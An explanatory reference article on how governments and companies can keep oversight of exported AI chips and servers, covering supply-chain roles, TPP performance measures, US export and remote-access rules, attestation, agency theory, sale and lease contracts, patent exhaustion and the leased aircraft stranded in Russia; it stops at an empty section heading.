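# Keeping oversight of AI computing hardware after it is shipped to another party

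## The hardware, the parties and their roles

Companies train and run advanced AI systems on specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). The chips are installed in servers, and data centres house hundreds or thousands of these servers. The data centre is very often in another country. For example, a California company may design a chip that is made in Taiwan and installed in a Malaysian data centre, where one company owns it, a second runs it and a third rents time on it. The shipper, meaning the party that sends the hardware or authorises its export, often wants to retain some control after delivery over where the hardware is, who uses it and what they use it for.

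Governments want to oversee AI through its hardware because the other ingredients are hard to control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that people can easily share data, algorithms and trained models, while a chip is a physical object. They give four reasons why computing power suits regulation. First, large-scale AI work takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Second, whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Third, anyone with access to a chip can measure its computing power. Fourth, a few firms dominate the main steps of chip production.

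Shipment changes how useful these properties are and who benefits from them. Whoever physically holds a chip can keep others away from it, so this power passes to the recipient on delivery. Concentrated production helps a government stop future deliveries but does little to help it control chips already delivered. A large data centre remains easy to spot from outside, but an observer can't learn about its customers from its walls and power lines.

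### One server, from designer to tenant

A server with eight Nvidia H100s is a convenient reference point because the chip's specifications are public, though it is no longer Nvidia's fastest. Nvidia designs the chip and supplies its firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs it, but has no chip factory of its own. PNY's *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*, a datasheet from a company that sells the cards, lists the manufacturing process as one that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, tailored for Nvidia.

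The foundry knows what design it prints and how many wafers it has delivered, but it cannot see the data centre where the chips end up. US export rules do rely on the foundry for a different check, on whose designs it prints. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that foundries and the companies that package and test chips must presume that advanced logic chips fall under the controls if the designer is not approved or authorised. A November 2026 rule left them fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

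The next party is the server maker. NVIDIA (2024) lists an eight-GPU machine of its own and four- or eight-GPU machines from partner firms. The maker can record which serial numbers went into each machine and who first bought it, but after a resale or two that record may no longer help locate the machine. Some contact with the machine can continue through software. According to a datasheet on Cisco's site, NVIDIA bundles a five-year software subscription with H100s for mainstream servers. NVIDIA also offers a monitoring service that customers can install. A subscription provides only weak oversight, however, because a buyer who never asks for support still has a working computer.

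The exporter, which sends the server across the border, may be Nvidia, the server maker, a distributor, or a cloud company moving its own equipment. It sees the order, the delivery address and whatever the customer chooses to say about the purpose, and it can refuse to ship. No party earlier in the supply chain has a stronger control, and the exporter loses this one on delivery. For some sales to China, a laboratory must also test a sample from each batch before it leaves the United States. This requirement comes from *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The laboratory must be headquartered in the US and have no stake in the deal. It confirms that the chips are as fast as the exporter claims and no faster, but has no role after delivery.

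Once the hardware arrives, the recipient takes possession and can read the serial numbers, open the case, sell the server on, or move it elsewhere. The operator, who runs the data centre, controls the doors, the electricity, the network and the user accounts. Operators see more than anyone else in the chain, including which customer has which machine, when people log in, how much power each rack draws, and how much data goes in and out. But an operator has commercial reasons not to pry, and may be unable to read what a customer computes if the customer encrypts its work.

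The tenant rents the computing power and chooses the workload, which is the computation the machine performs, such as training a model or answering users' requests. It will probably never see the server. The tenant may also use the computing power on behalf of someone else. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale warns exporters about a permitted customer who rents capacity and then trains or supplies models for someone the rules exclude.

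One company can own, operate and use the hardware, as is often the case at the largest technology firms. Elsewhere, these roles are split between companies. A property developer has the land and the grid connection, a lender or leasing company has the money for chips, a specialist firm knows how to keep thousands of them running, and an AI developer may need all of them for three months and then none. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that BIS redesigned a permit scheme for data centres to reflect that different parties may own the building, guard it, own the computing equipment, control the logins, and use the computing power. The scheme was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS rescinded in November 2026, but these five roles exist with or without the rule.

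The division of roles matters because a promise binds only the party who made it. A shipper may have a firm commitment from the owner but none from the tenant, whom the owner may never have met. The shipper's evidence is similarly limited, because most of what it could learn about users is in the operator's logs.

### Measuring the hardware

In its rules on powerful chips, the US measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Longer numbers are more precise but take more work to process, and much AI computation can use short ones.

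The technical note *peak FLOPS* calculates the 16-bit speed of an H100 chip from its specifications. The chip has 528 tensor cores, which are circuits built for the matrix arithmetic that AI relies on. Each core can do 512 pairs of multiplications and additions per clock cycle, which by convention count as 1,024 operations. The clock runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second.

528 × 1,024 × 1.83 billion ≈ 989 trillion operations a second

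989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

Anyone who calculates the H100's TPP from its datasheet will probably get double the correct figure. NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion operations per second, with an asterisk indicating that this assumes sparsity, a technique in which two of every four values are zero and the chip skips them. The chip does no more arithmetic than before, but NVIDIA counts the skipped operations as done. TPP uses the lower figure, which excludes them. The difference matters legally because the BIS rule on sales to China offers a more lenient review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. With a TPP of 15,800 and a bandwidth of roughly 3,000 gigabytes a second, the H100 is within both limits, but the asterisked speed would make it appear to be far above the TPP limit.

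Multiplying by bit length stops a seller from changing the score by quoting a different number format. At 8 bits the H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second without sparsity, and 1,979 × 8 gives the same score of about 15,800. The score does depend on the version of the H100. These figures are for the SXM version, which goes into the big eight-GPU servers. The version on a standard plug-in card runs slower and scores about 12,100.

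TPP adds up across machines. A server with eight H100s has a TPP of about 127,000, so the November 2026 rule on data centres begins to apply at about 95 such servers, or 12 million TPP. TPP measures only capacity, so a chip still in its box has the same TPP as one that is training a model.

### Export licences, remote access and attestation

An export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods to a particular party, usually on conditions. US law extends the licence requirement to re-export, which is shipment from one foreign country to another, and to in-country transfer, which is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country. End use means what the hardware is used for and who benefits. A transfer can therefore occur without anyone touching the server. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the owner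 or operator of chips already installed in a foreign data centre may need new permission when the chips' use changes.

Licensing also gives a state a shipper's role, though it never owns the goods. No controlled chip can lawfully go to China without the consent of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which attaches conditions that make the US seller answerable for the buyer's customers. The seller must certify that the buyer will screen its customers and keep unauthorised ones from using the machines over a network. It must also list any remote users located in, or with parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

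The state has none of the powers of an owner. It has no title under which to take the machines back and no password to log in to them. Much of what it knows about the buyer comes from paperwork supplied by a company that wants the sale. BIS reserves the right to check the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate, but it can use that right only as far as it has access to what it needs to check.

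Remote access means using a machine's computing power over a network without possessing the machine. Nearly all tenants work this way, but for years export law did not clearly cover it, because a landlord who rents out computing time ships nothing. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that, as a result, companies based in China appeared able to rent time elsewhere on the most advanced chips, which they could not lawfully buy, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against using data centres in third countries to get round the restrictions.

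The law still has no settled definition of "remote access." WilmerHale notes that the new rule leaves the term undefined. The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, defines it as access by a foreign person through a network connection from somewhere other than the item's location. The definition covers such access only if the Secretary of Commerce finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by mid-November.

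Attestation is a signed statement from a device about its identity and the state of its firmware or software, which another party checks. In a typical scheme, the manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip and vouches for the matching public key. The checker sends a random number. The chip signs that number together with digital fingerprints of the software it has loaded, and the checker verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of known good ones. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. A valid reply is good evidence that a genuine chip is running approved firmware, but it doesn't show where the chip is or who is renting it. The request also has to pass through the operator's network, and if the operator leaves it unanswered, a remote checker can't easily tell the refusal from a power cut.

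### Three situations

How much of this a shipper has to worry about depends on what it gives up when it ships the hardware. It gives up the most when a state authorises a sale abroad, as the United States may now do for buyers in China of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100. Ownership, possession and the administrator's password all go to the buyer. The state keeps only its law, which the buyer may or may not have reason to fear, and its power over future shipments, which the buyer probably cares about.

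A company that runs its own machines in another country gives up much less control. An American cloud provider with a data centre in Malaysia can be exporter, recipient, owner and operator at once. It knows its serial numbers and its customers, and it can close an account from head office. Its home government can also reach it through domestic courts. US rules partly reflect this. Morrison Foerster reports that the new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries excludes recipients with US headquarters, provided that the supplier files reports. But WilmerHale finds no such exception in the controls on remote access. BIS seems willing to rely on an American company to keep hold of the chips, but not to assume that it rents them to the right people. The machines are also still abroad, with local staff and under local law, and if the company only leases floor space, a landlord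 controls access to the building.

It is rarer for a state to place its own servers abroad. Estonia keeps copies of important government records on its own machines in a Luxembourg data centre, under a 2017 agreement in which Luxembourg promised to treat the premises as inviolable, much like an embassy. Estonia, as the shipper, still owns the servers and controls the logins. If Luxembourg broke its promise, Estonia could protest diplomatically but would have no practical way to enter the data centre. The Estonian servers are a small backup site. A hall of AI servers would need far more electricity and many more on-site staff, and the host would supply both.

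The three cases differ widely in who owns the machine and who can log in to it, but in each, someone other than the shipper can unplug the machine or send an official to do it. Before shipment, the shipper could inspect the hardware, decide who used it and switch it off. Which of those roles can it keep once the machines are in someone else's building?

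## What it means to keep oversight after shipment

A shipper keeps oversight of hardware after delivery if it still has the authority to set terms for the hardware, evidence of whether others follow those terms, and a way to respond if they don't.

The closest scholarly parallel is the idea of accountability in political science. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines it as a right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they haven't. In their account, both sides must generally recognise the standards and the overseer's authority, so a state that simply forces another to comply isn't holding it accountable. Continued oversight is a slightly looser idea, because export law can count as authority even where the recipient's government resents it. But if the recipient rejects the shipper's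 authority, the shipper can rely only on leverage, such as its control of future supplies.

Grant and Keohane also separate accountability, which works after the event, from checks that stop an action beforehand. Their American examples are impeachment and the presidential veto. An export licence resembles the veto, because nothing may leave until the government agrees. After delivery, the shipper's power is usually closer to impeachment, because it can penalise a breach only after it happens, though the prospect of a penalty may prevent one.

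A shipper may want to oversee where the hardware is, who operates it, and what it computes and for whom. For each of these, the shipper needs separate authority, evidence and a response, which makes nine combinations. The table is this reference's own analysis, and its entries are examples.

| | Where the hardware is | Who operates it | What it computes and for whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authority to set terms** | A named site, and a right to refuse any move | A right to approve the operator and any new owner of it | Limits on tenants and workloads that bind whoever rents the machines |
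| **Evidence on whether others keep them** | Serial numbers read on site, or electronic location checks | Company registers, and a list of who holds administrator accounts | Customer records, usage logs, or checks on the workload |
| **Means of response** | A right to demand the hardware back | Withdrawal of approval, or an end to software support | Power to have a tenant's account suspended |

The columns matter more than the rows because a single missing entry in a column means the shipper doesn't oversee that fact, however good the other entries are.

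Terms that look similar can need very different evidence. Mondaq reports that one permit scheme in the now rescinded AI Diffusion Rule required an authorised company to keep at least 75% of its controlled advanced chips in the United States and certain allied countries. Confirming that percentage requires counting the company's chips everywhere, whereas an inspector can confirm that a particular server is in a particular building by going there.

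Sastry and colleagues use slightly different categories. They argue that computing power can improve the visibility of AI development, the allocation of resources among developers, and the enforcement of rules. Visibility and enforcement correspond roughly to evidence and response. Allocation means influence over which AI systems get built and by whom, and a shipper exercises most of it when it chooses its customers. After shipment, it can influence allocation only through terms it can still enforce.

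### Ownership, possession, operational control and visibility

People often treat these four things as signs of oversight, but each can exist without the others and without oversight.

For example, a finance company may buy servers and lease them to a data centre for five years. It owns the servers, but it has never seen them and cannot log in to them. The lease covers payments but not use, so the company is paid every month but receives no reports on how the servers are used.

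A customs warehouse may hold the same servers for a week while they wait for clearance. If the crates are sealed, the warehouse keeper may not know they contain chips.

A company can have operational control of computing hardware from another continent. For example, an engineering contractor with the administrator's passwords can start or shut down every machine in a data hall that its staff have never visited. It can do this without owning the machines, deciding who may rent them, or being able to read the tenants' encrypted work.

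An analyst with satellite photographs has visibility. She can count a site's cooling units and estimate how much electricity it uses, but she can't set any conditions. If she sees something alarming, she can only tell somebody who has the power to act.

A party can also oversee hardware without owning it, possessing it or holding its passwords. A national regulator that licenses data centres, for example, could set terms, demand records and withdraw a licence without owning or running any servers. It would need some visibility into the data centres, because oversight requires evidence, but it would also have the right to act on what it saw.

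A sale does not have to end the relationship between the parties. Jensen and Meckling (1976) point out in *Theory of the Firm* that sales generally carry continuing contracts between seller and buyer. A buyer can often demand a remedy if the product doesn't work, which is why some sellers specify that all sales are final. In that example the seller has obligations to the buyer, but a shipper that wants oversight needs the buyer to have obligations to the shipper. The buyer has no reason to accept them unless the shipper insists before delivery.

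### Four test cases

Suppose a bank that rents a server to detect fraud lets its contract lapse, and an AI developer rents the server instead. The operator is the same and the server hasn't moved, so a location check will still pass. If the shipper's terms cover only the site and the operator, the shipper has no oversight of what the server now computes or for whom.

Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia raised the same problem on a large scale. The US rule on changed use gives officials some authority over such cases, but a shipper that wants to keep oversight when the tenant changes also needs a way to learn of the change without relying on the operator to report it.

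Suppose another company buys the operator. The building, staff and tenants may stay the same. If the buyer acquires the operator's shares, the company that made promises to the shipper still exists and is bound by them. But different people now control it, and they may want different customers.

Evidence that a company using the chip has been bought is in company registers and shareholder agreements, which go out of date. Measuring the chip won't reveal the purchase, because its signed attestation can be the same before and after. BIS expects exporters to keep records of whether a data centre's customers have owners in restricted countries, according to the National Law Review, but a record made before a takeover won't show the new owner.

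The purchase may also weaken the shipper's ability to respond. *The Sovereignty Gap in Compute*, a think-tank paper from the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, explains that a company with US headquarters must obey a valid US court order for data in its possession, custody or control, wherever the data are stored. If such a company sells its Malaysian subsidiary to a foreign firm, American courts may no longer be able to use such an order to obtain the subsidiary's records.

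In a third situation, the shipper can monitor the hardware perfectly but has no right to act on what it sees. American officials could have been close to this position before 2026. According to WilmerHale, BIS had advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. An official with a complete list of those renting computing capacity in Malaysia might have recognised several Chinese AI developers but had no clear rule to cite against most of them.

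The official would have had some authority to object. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes a policy under which supplying chips to a data centre that trains AI models for Chinese companies was a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use. If a foreign company trained a model capable of supporting such uses, the US could add it to the Entity List, a list of foreign parties that face extra licensing requirements. The official would have found it harder to object to a Chinese company training an ordinary chatbot.

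BIS now maintains that the restriction on renting chips to Chinese companies dates from 2023, according to the National Law Review. If that is right, the authority has existed since then, although many operators could reasonably have believed otherwise. Grant and Keohane would consider this a serious defect, because accountability depends on both sides recognising the standard.

The reverse case is a strict contract with no way to check compliance. It might ban certain customers by name, cap the number of servers any one tenant may rent, and set a heavy penalty for a breach. Every January the operator sends a letter confirming that it has complied. The shipper has the authority to penalize a breach but can't tell when one has occurred. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision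 "real authority". The shipper here has formal authority, but the operator has most of the real authority because it holds nearly all the information.

### Why delegation loosens control

Economists study such situations in principal-agent theory. Ross's *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973) describes a relationship in which one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal. This definition would hardly cover a data centre that has bought its servers, because it isn't acting on the shipper's behalf. Arrow's *The Economics of Agency* (1984) takes a wider view. It suggests that in pollution control society is the principal and the polluter is the agent, because the polluter's choices affect society and society can't fully monitor them. A data centre whose tenants worry a foreign government fits this pattern.

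One remaining difference is that the principal in the standard model pays the agent and can make the fee depend on results, whereas a shipper that has sold its hardware receives the money. The shipper has usually been paid in full by the time a problem arises, so any incentive has to come from something it still controls, such as a deposit or the recipient's next order.

Arrow distinguishes hidden action from hidden information. With hidden action, the principal can't see what the agent does and can't work it out from the result, because luck affects the result too. Suppose a year passes and the shipper hears of no prohibited tenants. The operator may have screened its customers carefully, or it may have screened nobody and been lucky. With hidden information, the principal may see the agent's decision but lacks the facts behind it. For example, the shipper learns that the operator has accepted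 a newly founded Singapore company whose papers are in order. The operator's sales staff have met the people who will use the machines, but the shipper hasn't.

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) gives an example of how hidden action reduces welfare. The more effort an agent puts into repairing a machine, the longer it runs on average before breaking down. Under the best contract, the agent puts in one unit of effort if the owner can observe it, but half a unit if the owner can observe only how long the machine runs. The expected running time also halves, and a weighted measure of the two parties' welfare falls from 3/4 to 9/16.

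These figures depend on the formulas Holmstrom chose and don't apply to data centres, but the reason for the loss does. The owner can't see the repairer's effort, so it has to encourage effort by rewarding good results and penalising bad ones, which leaves the repairer bearing the risk of bad luck. A shipper creates the same problem if it fines an operator for every prohibited tenant, however well the tenant hid its identity. Operators may then demand a lower price for the hardware or buy it from somebody else.

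Ross observes that monitoring an agent may be feasible in principle but not economically viable. Jensen and Meckling define the costs of an agency relationship as the sum of monitoring by the principal, bonding by the agent, and the residual loss. For AI servers, monitoring might mean paying inspectors. Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee its good behaviour, as when a data centre hires an outside auditor to reassure the shipper. The residual loss is the harm that remains because some of the operator's decisions still go against the shipper's interests.

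These costs build up when several parties are involved. Jensen and Meckling find them at every level of a company, because each manager depends on people he can't control perfectly. Similarly, an owner may sincerely promise the shipper that no prohibited company will use its servers, but keeping that promise depends on an operator, which in turn relies on what its tenants disclose.

Aghion and Tirole show mathematically how a right of approval loses its force when the principal is poorly informed. Let E be the probability that the principal learns enough to judge the options for itself, and e the probability that the agent does. Let B be the value to the principal of its own preferred option, and αB the value it can expect from the agent's preferred option. Before the cost of finding things out, the principal's expected gain is:

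E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Suppose a shipper may approve or reject every new tenant but has the staff to investigate only one proposal in five, so it makes an informed choice 20% of the time (E = 0.2). The operator nearly always knows its customers, so e = 0.9. The operator's choice therefore goes through 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), although the contract gives it no right to choose. If α is 0.3, the shipper's expected gain is about 0.42B. With full information, it would be B minus the cost of getting that information.

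Two of the model's assumptions fit shippers badly. The first is that the agent's choice will benefit the principal on average, which is why an uninformed principal approves whatever the agent proposes. But if a bad tenant could do serious harm, the shipper may be better off rejecting every customer it hasn't investigated, even though this would leave many machines idle and anger the operator. The second is that the principal can always overrule the agent, but an operator in another country may rent out the machines without asking the shipper.

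A right of approval can reduce what the shipper learns. Aghion and Tirole find that when the two sides' aims differ enough, an agent (here, the operator) may share less information with a principal (the shipper) who has formal authority, for fear of how the principal will use it. An operator that expects the shipper to veto a profitable customer has a reason to describe that customer vaguely.

### "We attached conditions, so we kept control"

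To show that a shipper kept control by attaching conditions to a sale, someone defending the sale must establish several further premises, each with its own evidence.

1. The conditions cover what the shipper cares about, including changes after delivery. The text of the contract or licence is the evidence here. A reader should check whether it has a term for a new tenant, a new owner of the operator and a move to another site.
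2. The conditions bind whoever could break them. This takes signed commitments from the operator and its tenants, or a law that applies to them where they are. The owner's signature alone isn't enough.
3. The shipper would find out about a breach. It needs a source of information that the recipient can't edit, and a test of how well that source works. For example, investigators could pose as prohibited customers, try to rent machines, and count how often the shipper noticed. A clean record is weak evidence, because good behaviour and poor detection both produce one.
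4. The shipper could respond to a breach, and would. The evidence is a legal power, a practical way to use it, and preferably some past occasion on which the shipper did so. A government that approved the sale to please an ally may be reluctant to punish that ally's leading technology company.
5. The response, or the expectation of it, would change what the recipient does. For this, the shipper needs to know how long a response takes, how long the harm takes, and how recipients have behaved when they faced similar penalties.

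If a shipper adds more conditions, one of them is more likely to cover a given breach, but the shipper is less likely to be able to check them all. Arrow notes that a complicated contract is costly to write, understand and verify, which pushes people towards simple ones.

The argument also depends on all five premises being true. If each has a 90% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

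A defender of the sale could reasonably reply that recipients often keep their promises without being watched. Arrow gives the example of medicine, where patients can't monitor how hard their doctors try, but professional ethics and reputation do much to keep doctors diligent. A large data-centre company may likewise refuse prohibited tenants because a scandal would drive away other customers. That would be a good reason to expect compliance, but it would do little to show that the shipper had kept control, since the company would probably refuse those tenants even if the shipper had attached no conditions.

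Together, the five premises would show that the shipper has kept oversight. "Control" is too strong a word because the operator still decides from day to day what the machines do, and a written condition doesn't give that power back to the shipper.

### Partial oversight

Oversight comes in degrees in practice, though this definition may make it seem all or nothing. A paper from the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure makes a similar point about "sovereign" computing, meaning computing that a customer controls independently of outsiders. It argues that sovereignty is a spectrum with at least seven dimensions, including power supply, data security and legal jurisdiction, but that companies sell it as something a customer either has or lacks.

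In Holmstrom's model, any additional information about an agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off if their contract makes the agent's reward depend on it. A shipper that inspects a site once a year is therefore better off than one that never does, but only if the findings can have consequences for the recipient.

The definition therefore sets a minimum. To oversee a fact at all, a shipper needs some authority, some evidence and some means of response. Each of these can be strong or weak, but strength in one doesn't make up for the absence of another. For example, inspecting weekly instead of annually doesn't improve oversight if the shipper has no right to act on the findings. Strong oversight in one column of the table also doesn't provide oversight in another, so a shipper that knows a server's location to the metre may still know nothing about its tenant.

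How much oversight is enough depends partly on how fast the harm happens. Suppose an inspector visits every three months, counts the servers and reads the customer list. If the operator secretly sells some servers on a random day, the shipper will find out after about six weeks on average, which may be soon enough to trace them and hold back the next delivery. But a prohibited tenant could arrive just after one visit, train a model for six weeks and leave well before the next. Even if the inspector then found the tenant's name on the list, the tenant would already have the model.

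## Sale, lease and hosting contracts

Unlike a government, which can set terms for hardware by passing a law, a private shipper needs either ownership of the machines or a promise from whoever has them. Its rights depend mostly on whether it sells the machines, leases them, or keeps them and runs them in someone else's building (called hosting or colocation). The table gives the usual position under English and American law, though a contract can change parts of it.

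| | Sale | Lease | Hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who owns the machines** | The buyer, usually from delivery | The shipper | The shipper |
| **Who runs them** | The buyer, or an operator it hires | The lessee, or an operator it hires | The shipper, in the host's building |
| **Who may inspect** | The buyer, and the seller only if the contract allows it | The lessee, and the lessor as far as the lease allows it | The shipper, if the host lets its staff in |
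| **What the shipper can do about a breach** | Usually claim money | End the lease and demand the machines back | Move the machines out, or claim money from the host |
| **What happens on resale** | The new owner takes the machines free of the seller's terms | The lessee generally has no title to sell | The host can sell the building but not the machines |

A seller can negotiate continuing rights over hardware it has sold. Suppose a company sells 100 servers to a Malaysian data centre under a contract that lets the seller inspect them once a year, bans certain tenants, and forbids resale without the seller's consent. If the buyer breaks one of these terms, a court will normally award the seller compensation for its loss. But the seller may have trouble showing a loss, because it has already been paid and a prohibited tenant on servers it no longer owns costs it nothing. The contract can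 fix a sum for each breach, although English and American courts may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment.

The seller also can't keep ownership of the hardware just by saying so in the contract. The Uniform Commercial Code, the model for sales law in nearly every US state, treats such a clause as security for what the buyer owes, much like a mortgage. A seller who wants the machines back after a breach would do better with an express right to repurchase them.

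A lessor is in a stronger position than a seller because it still owns the machines. If the lessee lets a prohibited customer use them, the lessor can end the lease and ask a court to order their return. But it can't enter the data centre at will, because the lessee has a right to possession for the agreed period. The lessor may also be reluctant to use its rights. If it ends a five-year lease after two years, it loses three years' rent and has to find another customer for ageing chips, and a finance company may be much less worried about the breach than a foreign ministry would be.

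Under hosting, the shipper's own staff hold the administrator passwords and choose the tenants, so the shipper doesn't need a promise about either. US companies that operate data centres in the Gulf rely on broadly similar arrangements. The contract with the host covers floor space, electricity, cooling and access to the building. Such contracts often let the host cut the power or hold on to the equipment if the shipper doesn't pay. If the building is sold, the new owner generally has to respect a lease of the floor space, but perhaps not a mere permission to keep machines there.

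### Later buyers and the limits of patents

Resale is the weak point of a sale contract because of privity, the rule that a contract can impose duties only on the people who agreed to it. If the Malaysian data centre sells its 100 servers to a company in Jakarta, that company has promised the original seller nothing, so it doesn't have to admit inspectors or turn tenants away. The original seller can sue the Malaysian company for reselling without consent, but this won't bring the servers back, and the Malaysian company may have no money left to pay damages.

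A careful seller will therefore require its buyer to obtain the same promises, made directly to the original seller, from anyone who buys the servers next. This works only if every owner in the chain does it, and an owner is most likely to omit the promises when selling to someone who could not have bought from the original seller.

Patents once seemed to offer a way around privity, because a patent owner can sue anyone who uses or sells the invention without permission, even someone who signed no contract. Snell & Wilmer's *Supreme Court Decision Limits Post-Sale Restrictions by Patent Owners* explains that Lexmark, an American printer company, charged customers less for a toner cartridge if they agreed to use it only once and not to transfer it. Impression Products, which had made no such agreement, resold refilled cartridges, and Lexmark sued it for patent infringement.

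In May 2017, the US Supreme Court ruled against Lexmark in *Impression Products v. Lexmark*, holding that a patent owner that sells an item keeps no patent rights in it, whatever restrictions it attached and wherever it made the sale. Lawyers call this patent exhaustion. The patent scholar Rantanen reports that the justices voted 8–0 on sales within the United States and 7–1 on sales abroad. He quotes their reasoning that goods in commerce shouldn't carry a "legal cloud on title" as they change hands. Calling the sale "conditional" makes no difference if title passes to the buyer, according to Schwabe's *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc*.

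An American chip designer that has sold its chips therefore can't use its US patents to stop a second-hand buyer from renting them to a forbidden customer. US patents generally have no force in Malaysia anyway, so they would be little use for machines there. A Malaysian patent might help, but Malaysia would apply its own rule on whether a sale exhausts the patent.

Patents still give some control over the first sale. Midpage's *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark Int'l, Inc* (2017) summarises two older decisions about manufacturers that work under a patent owner's licence. The patent owner can sue if the manufacturer knowingly sells outside the terms of the licence, but a sale within those terms ends the patent rights in the item. A designer that licenses its chips to other manufacturers can therefore limit whom they sell to, but a shipper already has plenty of control before the first sale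 and needs help controlling resale.

The Supreme Court left open the possibility of enforcing such terms as contracts, but Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Holds That Patent Exhaustion Applies to All Sales* (2017) notes that Lexmark's situation shows the practical limits of doing so. Lexmark would have had to sue its customers one by one over used cartridges. A server seller has far fewer customers, knows their names and may have millions of dollars at stake in a single order, so its threat to sue the first buyer is more credible.

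To bind a later buyer, the seller needs either something the buyer wants or a law that applies without the buyer's agreement. Export law applies to later holders in this way. Software can be something the buyer wants, and because companies usually license it instead of selling it, the seller can set terms for later owners too. But the seller has no leverage over an owner that can manage without updates.

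### Leased aircraft in Russia

A lease avoids the problem of resale, at least in principle, because the lessor still owns the goods whoever has them. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 severely tested this kind of ownership for airliners, which, like AI servers, are expensive, movable and often owned by a company in one country and operated by a company in another. At the time, Russian airlines were flying 515 aircraft leased from foreign companies, worth about $10 billion, according to *Pourquoi la Russie refuse de rendre plus de 200 Airbus et Boeing* (Yehaiten, 2026).

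The English judgment *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025) recounts that the United States tightened its export controls on the day Russia invaded Ukraine. The EU then banned the supply of aircraft to Russia and gave lessors until 28 March to wind up existing leases. Lessors therefore had to end leases even with airlines willing to keep paying. AerCap, an Irish company and the world's largest aircraft lessor, asked Russian airlines on 26 February to fly its aircraft to France, Spain or Ireland. By 10 March it had terminated all the leases at issue.

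The Russian government acted about as quickly. On 5 March its aviation agency recommended that airlines stop flying foreign-owned aircraft abroad, where lessors might seize them. An export ban took effect on 10 March, two weeks after the invasion. Later that month, new rules let airlines register the aircraft in Russia without the lessors' consent. The transport minister told a parliamentary committee that Western countries wouldn't release aircraft sent there for servicing because "we took someone else's property". In June he denied that Russia had expropriated anything.

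All the lessors in the case concluded that they couldn't recover an aircraft inside Russia. Where possible, AerCap waited for an aircraft to leave. It followed the aircraft by flight tracking or with the airline's help, and ended the lease if it hadn't already. It then obtained a letter from the registering authority confirming that the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness was suspended, and asked the destination country to ground the aircraft.

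AerCap recovered 18 of the 28 aircraft it had leased to three airline businesses with strong ties to Turkey, and most of those 18 were already outside Russia when it invaded Ukraine. AerCap also recovered several others that were abroad for maintenance or return. It recovered only one aircraft, in Turkey, without the airline's cooperation.

A lessor might struggle to recover an aircraft even when the airline cooperates or the aircraft is grounded. The airline Azur arranged to fly one of AerCap's aircraft to Egypt and declare a technical fault there so that AerCap could have it seized. The plan worked, but Egypt, reportedly under Russian pressure, didn't hand over the aircraft until October at the earliest. In Sri Lanka, AerCap obtained a court order in June against an Aeroflot aircraft. Russia threatened to withdraw a facility for exporting oil and gas to Sri Lanka, Aeroflot announced that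 it would stop flying there, and the authorities released the aircraft after four days.

Yehaiten reports that 407 of the 515 aircraft stayed in Russia and that the parties had settled their disputes over 204 of them by 2025. The other 108 include some that foreign authorities seized and others that airlines returned or bought. The Insider's *Правительство разрешит российским авиакомпаниям еще два года пользоваться иностранными самолетами* also gives totals of 515 and 407, but reports 202 settlements. Both articles rely on the Russian newspaper *Vedomosti*. The figure of 515 is uncertain, as Butcher cites a Russian government plan that put the number of foreign-leased passenger aircraft at about 700 in April 2022.

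The settlements suggest that legal title kept some of its value. An aircraft with a disputed owner risks seizure whenever it lands abroad, which gave lessors bargaining power. According to Expert's *Минтранс предложил продлить особый режим эксплуатации иностранных самолетов*, airlines need a settlement before they can use an aircraft on international routes. When ownership changes hands, it goes to a specially created Russian company, which spent about 300 billion roubles of public money on purchases in 2022 and 2023.

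The owner of a leased aircraft can try to recover it when it lands at a foreign airport, but a leased server doesn't have to move. An operator that refused to return leased servers could keep them in the same building for the rest of their working lives and sell their computing power over the network, perhaps to customers in several countries. Delay would also hurt the owner more, because an AI chip loses its commercial value much sooner than an airliner does. In November 2026 the Russian transport ministry was proposing to let airlines keep using the leased aircraft until the end of 2028, almost seven years after the invasion of Ukraine. By then a chip from 2022 would be several generations old.

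### The insurance judgment

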